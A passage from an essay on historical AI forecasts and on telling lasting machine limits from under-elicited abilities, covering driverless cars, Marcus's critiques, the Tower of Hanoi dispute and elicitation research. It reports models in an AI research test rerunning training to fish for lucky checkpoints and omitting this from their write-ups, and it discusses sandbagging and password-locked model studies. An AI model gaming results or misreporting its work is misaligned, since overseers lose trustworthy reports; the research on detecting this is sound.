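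In a famous 1960 forecast, Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a forecast that computers would make human workers unnecessary, but in the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in jobs that involve rough, changing surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. He was applying the economic idea of comparative advantage, which implies that people would keep the jobs where machines beat them by least, even if machines could do everything. His forecast about employment was therefore much more moderate than people often assume, and his list of safer jobs has proved fairly accurate. But his claim about what machines could do was false in 1980 and is still false for much manual work.

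In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would obviously do better within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals still train and hire radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Some programs read certain scans as well as specialists, so his forecast about ability was partly right, but his career advice was bad because a radiologist's job includes more than reading scans.

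Forecasts about driverless cars are the clearest recent case of missed dates. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a list of twenty that executives had made by 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reported that eighteen were due by the end of 2025 and that none of the twenty had come true. By then Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was running taxis without drivers in five American cities. Brooks does not count them as truly driverless, because they request help from remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymos requested confirmation at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions.

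Brooks has a stake in this definition, because in 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He admits that Waymo already "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, although it still sometimes drops people away from their door. A judge who ignored the remote staff would probably count some of the executives' failed predictions as late or partial successes, and might count Brooks's as wrong.

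### The critics' wording

The negative verdicts should be examined in the same way. In this table, "scope" means the period or kind of machine that the critic limited the claim to.

| Claim | Scope | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no fully automatic translation of human quality | Foreseeable future | Held for over fifty years |
| Levy, 1968: no computer will beat him at chess | Ten years | Held |
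| Minsky and Papert, 1969: theorems about perceptrons | One kind of network | Still true |
| Pierce, 1969: general speech recognition is far away | Near future | Held for decades |
| Lighthill, 1973: no general problem solver | Before 2000 | Held |
| Hut, 1997: a win at Go may take a century | A hundred years | Failed after 19 years |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no program can choose the right meaning of "pen" | Any imaginable program | Failed |
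| Dreyfus, 1965, read literally: chess and Go need a new kind of machine | Any digital computer | Failed |

ALPAC's verdict on unedited translation also held for decades, at least for good-quality translation. The claims with a limited scope mostly did well, but Hut's claim, Lighthill's remark that handwriting recognition was out of reach, and Minsky and Papert's guess about networks with several layers were exceptions. Both claims about every possible computer failed.

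The comparison still suffers from the selection problem, since these are famous cases. A true claim that no possible machine can do something is never confirmed on a particular day, so it seldom makes a good story. Some such claims are very well supported. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the conservation of energy is in effect a prediction that every perpetual motion machine will fail, and the proof that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will stop is just as broad. The first claim rests on a well-tested law and the second on a theorem, but Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus had neither kind of support for their claims.

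Some sceptics' forecasts with fixed deadlines are also holding up. In 2018 Brooks predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, and that no deployed robot would carry parcels from a van to just inside the front door. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (August 2026) declared both predictions safe because he had seen no reliable demonstration of even one of the care tasks and no plausible demonstration of the delivery. He also forecast that driverless taxis would not reach fifty of the hundred biggest American cities before 2028, and he expects this to hold even if taxis with remote helpers count. Waymo planned to be in ten cities by the end of 2026, so it would have to reach five times as many within a year to prove him wrong.

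Brooks forecast delays, and he believes that human-like AI is possible in principle. Forecasts of delay are easier to get right than claims of impossibility, but his were still worth making because many people in 2018 thought them far too gloomy.

### Which mistake was more common?

Sceptics argue that the field's usual mistake has been optimism. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes repeated cycles of bold promises and disappointment, and blames them partly on how poorly we understand intelligence. Brooks (2017) wrote that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and 1980s and were doing so again. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) grants that experts have often called a technology impossible shortly before it appeared, but counters with failed forecasts about self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and the simulation of brains.

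The sceptics have a strong case on forecasts with dates up to about 2020. Anyone who predicted human-level AI by then was wrong, and the 1972 survey suggests that such predictions were common among specialists. A government that had planned around Simon's dates would have wasted a lot of money.

However, optimistic predictions that seem to have failed can still come true later. Mitchell's examples of promises that had proved harder to keep than expected were self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions. Millions of people now talk to AI companions, and language models have beaten doctors in several tests of diagnosis. When a predicted success arrives late, the optimist was wrong about the timing, but anyone who said it could not happen was also wrong. Deep Blue's win in 1997 came thirty years later than Simon had predicted, but it still refuted the view that no digital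 computer could play chess at that level.

Brooks quotes an adage by the futurist Roy Amara that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If that is right, optimists will tend to be wrong about dates, and pessimists will tend to be wrong when they say "never". Both groups can therefore be wrong about the same technology, and asking which was wrong more often mixes two questions.

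However, Amara's adage does not fit recent evidence on short-term forecasts. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had forecasters predict scores on AI benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other subjects) underestimated progress. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the true score was in "the far right tail" of what they had thought possible. The superforecasters missed by more than the AI experts.

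A larger exercise had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 superforecasters and specialists made in 2022, using the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially.

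These exercises come closer to a fair count than any collection of famous quotations, because the organisers fixed the questions and deadlines in advance and scored everyone who took part. But they cover only a few years, and the benchmark scores probably rose together because language models improved, so several wrong answers may come from failing to foresee that one improvement. It is also easier to improve a benchmark score than a robot's ability to wash an elderly person. The results are good evidence that informed people recently expected too little of AI on written tests, but they don't show whether the same people expect too little of robots.

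## Are failures of language models being misread in the same way?

Informed people may expect too little of AI partly because so much published research describes models that developers have already replaced. Researchers test a language model, write up the results and wait for peer review, and by the time the paper appears, a better model is available. Readers may then mistake the old model's failures for failures of AI in general.

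In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far behind the research is. They searched OpenAlex, a large index of academic papers, for work on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 records. They used a language model to select the 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and reported a numerical result.

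Gringras and Salahshoor compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The scale puts GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scores 142.0, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, scores 149.9. For each paper, they took the highest-scoring model tested and subtracted its score from the score of the best publicly available model at the time of the test.

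The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which one could be calculated. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year, so the median gap was equivalent to roughly ten months of progress. The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year. Researchers did move to better models, but only about two-thirds as fast as developers improved them.

The evidence that a gap exists is much better than the evidence for any particular size, because few papers state when the test took place. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those gave a date. For the rest, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. If they assumed no delay, the median gap rose to 14.84 points, and if they assumed a year, it fell to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only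 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. Researchers who report their dates may also choose models more carefully, so 3.52 could be too low for the whole literature.

Vague reporting adds to the uncertainty. The audit counted 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025 as testing nothing better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Only 174 of them named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others wrote "ChatGPT" without giving a version.

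The age of a tested model matters more when researchers draw conclusions beyond it, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models as a class. They had a language model label every abstract, then corrected for its errors using 231 abstracts that they had labelled themselves. The odds that an abstract would generalise in this way rose by about 23% a year. They describe an invented but typical case in which a team tests a small, cheap model without tools or reasoning and writes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and the result becomes a headline about AI. Readers of the ALPAC report similarly generalised from a few programs to all machines.

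Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether researchers who report failures choose weaker models and found no clear difference. Papers with negative conclusions used models 0.29 points closer to the best available, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away.

The delay still affects negative findings more. If an old model can do a task, its successors usually can too, but an old failure is poor evidence about a new model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* that one success is enough to show a potential ability, but one failure does not show that the ability is missing. The model may be too weak, its safety training may get in the way, or the prompt may be bad. They also warn against endlessly rewriting prompts for a task that the model cannot do.

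Even careful authors can misread a failure. Argyle and colleagues gave counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" as an example of a task that language models couldn't do, at least until new ones arrived. In August 2026, the forecaster Robert de Neufville mentioned in passing that models now get it right (de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

Gringras and Salahshoor did not re-run any of the studies, and they note that a finding isn't necessarily wrong because the model tested was behind the frontier. Some but not all of the failures would disappear with a current model, and the audit gives no way to estimate how many.

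### The same model with a different prompt

In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published about 8,500 primary-school arithmetic word problems. GPT-3 got most of them wrong, even after training on thousands of similar ones. The team extended the trend from smaller to larger models and estimated that reaching 80% would take a model with 10¹⁶ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3. They called this extrapolation naive and used it to argue for better methods.

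One such method required only a change to the prompt. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight sample problems with their answers into the prompt of a large model called PaLM, which then solved 18% of the test problems. When the samples also included the reasoning that led to each answer, PaLM solved 57%. Later that year Takeshi Kojima and colleagues left out the samples and added "Let's think step by step". This raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 10% to 41% on the same test, and from 18% to 79% on an easier one.

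Neither team changed the model. Kojima's result is stronger evidence that the model already had an ability that earlier prompts had failed to bring out, because the added sentence contains no arithmetic and so cannot have supplied the answers, whereas Wei's worked examples might have taught PaLM something about how to solve such problems. The theorems about what a transformer can compute in one pass suggest why writing out the steps helps.

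But even with the extra sentence, GPT-3 failed on 59 of every 100 problems. Wei also found that the method did little for small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps. Fixing the remaining failures required better models, and in 2023 GPT-4 solved 92% of the problems. GPT-3's original score was therefore low partly because the test did not bring out some of its ability, and partly because it lacked ability that later models acquired. Nobody could have separated the two causes from the score alone.

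### Marcus's lists

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has published many examples of language models' mistakes, so his criticism is unusually easy to check. In January 2020 he listed sentences that GPT-2 had completed absurdly. When six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 gave the new total as seventeen. It gave the sum of two trophies and one more as five. It gave the location of clothes left at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected as "my mom's house". Marcus concluded that it was time to invest in different approaches.

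GPT-3 came out a few months later, and Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tried it on 157 prompts. By their count, it succeeded on 71, failed on 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. They had written the prompts to look for weaknesses, so these results don't measure its error rate in ordinary use. The prompt for the best-known failure described someone with a bad cold who had accidentally poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the person drank it and died.

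Anyone can give these prompts to a current model, and it will answer that there are seven frogs and three trophies, that the clothes are at the dry cleaner's and that the juice is safe to drink. The prompts have been online for years, so a model might have memorised some of the answers, but changing the numbers or the drinks does not bring the old mistakes back.

Some of the failures were partly due to how the models were tested. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained to continue a text, not to answer questions about it, and a paragraph about someone who can't smell what is in their glass reads like the start of a murder mystery. However, the test format doesn't explain the answer of seventeen frogs.

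Marcus's lists are still accurate records of what GPT-2 and GPT-3 did. They were poor evidence that language models needed replacing, because later models, still trained mainly to predict text, learned to handle the same sentences. Eliminating particular mistakes does not answer Marcus and Davis's broader complaint that fluent text hides unreliable reasoning. Current models make fewer errors of this kind, but they still state falsehoods confidently.

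### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Marcus discussed a new study by Apple researchers under the headline "A knockout blow for LLMs?" *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed.

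The researchers chose models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet because outsiders could read their reasoning. They gave the models 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, with up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) per attempt. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

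Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the language model Claude Opus. He argued that the models had hit limits on the length of their answers. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for the 4,095 moves of a twelve-disk puzzle but not for the 8,191 moves of a thirteen-disk one.

However, most of the models collapsed before they reached nine disks, a puzzle that takes 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens. An earlier draft of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models had to repeat their list of moves at every step. Readers pointed out that this repetition was unnecessary, and Lawsen corrected the draft. He then argued that the models were choosing to stop early, and cited one model's statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain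 some failures, but the hard limit on length cannot explain the collapse.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks, and nearly all the programs were correct. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could write from memory. Lawsen's test shows that the models knew the method, while Apple's test required them to carry it out hundreds of times without a mistake.

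Small slips can produce a sudden collapse all by themselves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and never corrects a mistake, it completes m moves with probability pᵐ:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In this calculation the model is equally accurate on every move, yet at 99% accuracy per move its score falls from respectable to almost nothing when a few disks are added. A collapse on a graph therefore does not necessarily mean that reasoning stops working at that puzzle size. The calculation does not explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles.

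In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues found a way to keep errors from accumulating. They gave a small OpenAI model the method and the current position, asked for one move, and repeated the question until one answer was clearly ahead of the others. They then started afresh from the new position. The system solved a puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. Shojaee and colleagues had found a limit of one way of using these models, in which a single model writes out the whole solution in one go.

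Lawsen had a stronger objection to another puzzle, River Crossing. Several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own is there. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat with three seats for four or more pairs. With that boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so they had marked models as failing on versions that were impossible to solve.

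*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested both explanations. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks even when they could work through the puzzle a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer did not fully explain the failures. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

This success is less impressive than it sounds. Any solvable puzzle with more than five pairs needs a boat with at least four seats, which makes the puzzle easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, without ever separating an actor from their agent. With three pairs and a two-seat boat, the player has to split pairs up, and the shortest solution takes eleven crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at this in Apple's tests, although it could make the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi. *Empirical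 Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula by which three pairs and a boat have only 2⁷ = 128 possible arrangements, even counting those that break the rules. Impossible puzzles explain the zeros for six or more pairs, but the three-pair puzzle can be solved, so the failure there was real.

### Forecasters and bots

Since 2024 the forecasting website Metaculus has repeatedly compared AI systems with professional forecasters on questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the next quarter. Ten professionals form one team and the ten best bots form the other. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what actually happened divided by the professionals'. If the professionals gave 80% to an event that took place and the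 bots gave 65.5%, the bots would score −20. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the full series:

| Round | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the summer of 2025, these results appeared to show no progress in a year, and perhaps a decline. Metaculus now thinks the bots' true level might have been about −15 throughout, since each round had only about a hundred questions and the scores varied a lot. By the following spring, the gap had nearly closed. The difference in summer 2026 is too small to show that either team was better (p = 0.935).

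De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models "still can't compete with the best human forecasters". A year later he withdrew the claim, but said it had probably been true when he wrote it. The table supports him on both points. He had also suspected that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, and that judgement about the method has held up much less well.

Better models probably account for much of the change, but better use of them may too. Metaculus runs simple bots that have used much the same prompt since 2024. One of them won the round in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. The spring 2026 winner ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Stronger competition alone could have lowered the simple bots' rankings, so these results only suggest that better use of the models mattered.

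The best human forecasters are still ahead of the best individual bots. In the summer round, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results from a separate benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied with *Not So Fast*. The company said it had not found language models equal to its forecasters in client work, but admitted that the sample was small. It also said that Metaculus's professionals won every round "by a large margin", which was no longer true in 2026. De Neufville has a commercial interest on the other side, since he works with an AI forecasting company.

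### A failure that still stands

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, of whether AI can invent a new way to train AI. Epoch chose a recent paper on a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two models that had not seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

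On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. Epoch put the figure at 15% after accounting for much slower training and excluding improvements that came from luck. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5's notes describe the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to do well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

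Newer models had an advantage because their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique, though its output didn't mention the source of the idea. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the technique but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original. The models therefore had trouble getting a known idea to work, in addition to being short of ideas.

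The results are good evidence that a company could not have handed this project to either of the first two models and trusted the output. They are much weaker evidence about AI research in general, because Epoch tested only one problem and compared the models with a paper that had succeeded. Many human teams would use 3,000 hours of computing and find nothing worth publishing.

The results also do not show that AI cannot invent anything. OpenAI had published its AI-generated algorithm for the Fourier transform that same week. One reason progress has been faster in mathematics may be that a program can check a proof quickly and with certainty, whereas a training experiment takes hours and gives a noisy result.

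It is too early to tell whether the difficulty will last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Owen and Bye write that progress has been exceptionally fast, and they plan to repeat the test.

Some recent negative results cannot be explained by the use of old models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

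## How can a real limit be told from an immature or under-elicited capability?

A failed attempt is good evidence that a task is impossible only if the attempt would probably have succeeded had the task been possible. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that machines of some kind face a lasting limit at a task, and then one of them tries it and fails. If the limit exists, the machine was certain to fail. If there is no limit, it had some chance s of succeeding, so it failed with probability 1 − s. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of a limit:

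P(limit | failure) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − s))

- If s was 10%, this is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.63) ≈ 0.32.
- If s was 90%, it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07) ≈ 0.81.

A feeble attempt that fails should hardly change our minds, but a strong one should change them a lot.

Many failed attempts can provide more evidence of a limit than one, even if each attempt was weak, as long as they are independent. If there is no limit and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time, so ten failures raise the probability of a limit from 0.3 to 0.55. But if all ten teams use the same model of computer, which has a 90% chance of being too slow for the task and would otherwise let every team succeed, ten failures are no more informative than one and raise the probability only to 0.32.

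In practice nobody knows s. To estimate it, we need to know how often a test detects an ability that is present. Psychologists who study infants and animals faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model.

### Fair tests for people and machines

Firestone used experiments on image recognition to develop three rules for comparing people with machines. One is to give the machine human limitations. Changes too faint for people to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture, and some researchers concluded that human and machine vision work very differently. But the eye loses fine detail before the brain can use it, while the network receives every pixel. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still fool them. To make the networks label a cat as a dog, the researchers had to give the cat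 visibly doglike features, and people who glimpsed the picture called it a dog too.

It can also help to test people under the same constraints as the machine. Networks confidently label some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but their output is limited to a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than they would have by chance.

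A fair comparison of people and machines sometimes needs different test material for each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but below a certain size they suddenly fail, whereas neural networks seemed to get worse gradually. But experimenters had chosen those patches by testing people. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, chose patches by testing the network instead, and its accuracy dropped just as suddenly.

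Firestone then looked for a failure that these rules could not explain. Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre had trained nine convolutional networks, long the standard kind for recognising images, on pictures of simple shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but performed at or near chance when judging whether they were the same. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) concluded that such networks solve these problems by memorising examples. Firestone compared them to Nim, the chimpanzee who never mastered the grammar of sign language. He allowed that another test might still reveal the ability, but thought the result probably reflected a deep difference between people and the networks.

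Later networks did much better. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports that transformers already trained on captioned pictures could, under certain conditions, apply the relation to unfamiliar kinds of image with nearly 100% accuracy. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) found that convolutional networks could learn it too, once their training was changed to have them practise learning many related tasks. Some researchers had also suspected that the task required feedback, in which later stages of a network influence earlier ones, but Funke and colleagues found that it might not.

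Firestone's rules had worked as intended, since the original networks did lack the ability. A fair test can show that a machine lacks an ability, rather than having one that was under-elicited. It can't show that different training would fail to produce the ability, so it doesn't help to tell an immature capability from a lasting limit.

### When does an explanation become an excuse?

Millière and Rathkopf look for similar obstacles in language models. One is an auxiliary task demand, which is something a test requires in addition to the ability it is meant to measure. For example, asking a model whether "Every child has studied" is better English than "Every child have studied" also tests whether it can answer questions about grammar. A tester can avoid this by checking which sentence the model assigns a higher probability.

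*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared more and less demanding tests of grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning. Models scored lower on the more demanding tests, and the difference was greatest for models that were smaller or had less training. If this holds more widely, tests are most likely to understate the abilities of the first systems of a new kind.

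Interference inside a model can also hide an ability. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Partway through training, the model had formed a general method but still failed on new sums because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. It solved new sums after further training removed the memorised answers.

Someone could excuse any failure by blaming a hindrance. They could claim, for example, that a pocket calculator can write poetry but that every test so far has hindered it. *Deflating Deflationism* treats the problem as a search for the best explanation, in which a failure counts against an ability unless another explanation, consistent with the ability, is at least as good as the explanation that the system lacks it.

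An explanation of this kind is testable if it predicts that the machine will succeed once the hindrance is gone. Taylor Webb and colleagues had found that language models could solve puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" about as well as people. When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the models did worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version required counting letter positions, which the models did badly. When the team let GPT-4 write and run programs to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people. If it had still failed, their explanation would have looked much more like an excuse.

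Harding and Sharadin propose a stricter procedure, in which testers decide in advance how to tell whether a model is attempting the task. A model is attempting addition if its answer changes when the numbers change but stays the same when "plus" replaces "+". The testers discard answers that fail this check and count how many of the rest are right, so a wrong answer on a real attempt counts against the model. Setting the check in advance stops people from inventing excuses afterwards, but if the testers discard most of the answers, the few that remain are weak evidence. Harding and Sharadin's definition also makes it hard to prove that an ability is absent, because the model would have to fail under every set of conditions, and nobody can try them all.

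Testers should be equally forgiving of models and people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives an example from grammar, where critics may expect near-perfect scores from a model but dismiss people's mistakes as slips. If people's mistakes reflect distraction or poor memory, some of the model's may have similarly superficial causes. Human mistakes that reflect real gaps in knowledge should count against people too.

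### Hiding an ability and finding it again

Researchers can measure how well elicitation works by hiding an ability they know a model has, then trying to recover it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full performance through further training without the password.

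A single good worked example was often enough to recover most of the models' performance at writing code and solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. The models never fully recovered their ability to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, probably because they could not imitate the examples well. Poor examples from a weak model restored only part of the performance, however many the team used. When the team had no good examples but could recognise good answers, rewarding those answers often worked.

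For tasks like these, if the tester has good examples, training on them will probably bring out an ability the model has. If the training fails, the model probably lacks the ability. This inference is weaker for tasks that no person can do well, because nobody can supply good examples.

An ability that researchers have deliberately hidden may also be easier to recover than one that is naturally hard to reach. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a method may succeed on an easily unlocked model because the lock is weak, not because the method is strong, and it describes models that are harder to unlock. It also warns that a low score might mean the ability is gone rather than hidden.

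A model that improves after training did not necessarily have the ability already. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues found that training on one correct demonstration restored full performance in models with hidden abilities, but sometimes also improved models that had nothing hidden. Harding and Sharadin suggest distinguishing the two cases by how much computing the training takes. If a model learns a task with very little computing compared with its original training, it probably had most of the ability beforehand.

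Other work has measured how much ordinary models gain from better use. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a finished model, including prompting, tools and small amounts of extra training. They expressed each gain as the increase in original training computation that would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase.

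In a 2024 test by John Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.3% of real software faults when it had to write the correction directly from files selected by a search, and 12.5% when it had tools to open, edit and run the code. Bradley Brown and colleagues found a similar improvement from more computing time alone. On a smaller set of faults, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt each. With 250 attempts at each fault, at least one attempt worked for 56%. This depended on an automatic test that could identify the working attempt, which many tasks don't have.

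### Nine checks

We can use these experiments and the historical cases to draw up a list of checks for any claim that machines cannot do something.

1. Exact scope. The claim should specify the task, the kind of machine, the conditions and the period, since "this model without tools" and "any computer ever" need very different evidence. For a test of one model, Carro and colleagues would include its exact version and how the testers accessed it. A precise claim can still mislead readers who drop the qualifications, as happened with ALPAC.

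2. A proof. Only a proof can rule out machines that nobody has thought of. But it applies only where its assumptions hold, and it may concern inputs of unlimited length when users care about short ones.

3. Effort spent on elicitation. More effort makes s higher, so a failure means more. The effort counts for little if everyone has overlooked the same thing. Testers can also help too much. Greenblatt and colleagues would let a tester ask a model to imitate a professional translator, but not put a French–English dictionary in the prompt.

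4. The trend with scale and time. If larger or newer machines do steadily better, the ability is probably immature. If they do not, the method may have reached its limit. A pass-or-fail score can hide progress, however. On a task with ten steps, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 80% raises the overall score only from 0.1% to 11%, but a further rise to 95% takes it to 60%. Rising trends can also level off.

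5. A known cause of failure. If we know why a machine fails, we can remove the cause and try again. For example, a model that miscounts letters because it receives text in chunks should do better when the tester puts spaces between the letters. It is easy to stop at the first plausible cause, such as the limits on answer length in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi.

6. Equal conditions for people and machines. Without them, a difference in scores may come from the instructions or the time allowed. But as the same-different problem shows, a perfectly fair test of a badly trained machine can look like evidence of a deep limit.

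7. Occasional success. A machine that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has not met an absolute barrier, and developers may be able to make success more common. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks on which a model has practically no chance from those it can do reliably, and places the frontier of its learning in between. A few failures cannot show that a task has practically no chance of success. In Apple's puzzle tests, a model with a 10% chance of success would have failed all 25 attempts about 7% of the time. On the other hand, a success may be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks words at random, which would eventually answer any question correctly.

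8. Whether the argument rules out too much. If the same reasoning implies that some working machine is impossible, there is something wrong with the reasoning. Bar-Hillel's point about the infinity of facts, for example, would also stop a simple program from doing arithmetic about chairs. This check can encourage false hope when two tasks only look alike. In 1997 the size of the search tree was a poor argument against computer Go, since chess trees are also too big to search completely, but Go really was much harder for programs.

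9. A stated result that would refute the claim. Critics who specify one in advance cannot easily move the goal afterwards. But a machine might produce the result without the ability that the critic had in mind, for instance by memorising the answers. To guard against this, testers can change the details of the questions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* similarly defines a capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar items.

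### The checks applied to past verdicts

In the table, I apply the checks to five earlier verdicts, using only what people knew at the time. The last row is my reading of what each critic could reasonably have concluded.

| Check | Bar-Hillel, 1960: choosing the meaning of "pen" | Pierce, 1969: a general phonetic typewriter | Hut, 1997: beating people at Go | Lighthill, 1973: a general problem solver | Minsky and Papert, 1969: the perceptron theorems |
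|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Shifts between "foreseeable" and "ever" | Machines without a native speaker's knowledge | Perhaps a century or more | Before 2000 | One adjustable layer, limited inputs |
| Proof | None | None | None | Only for blind search | Yes |
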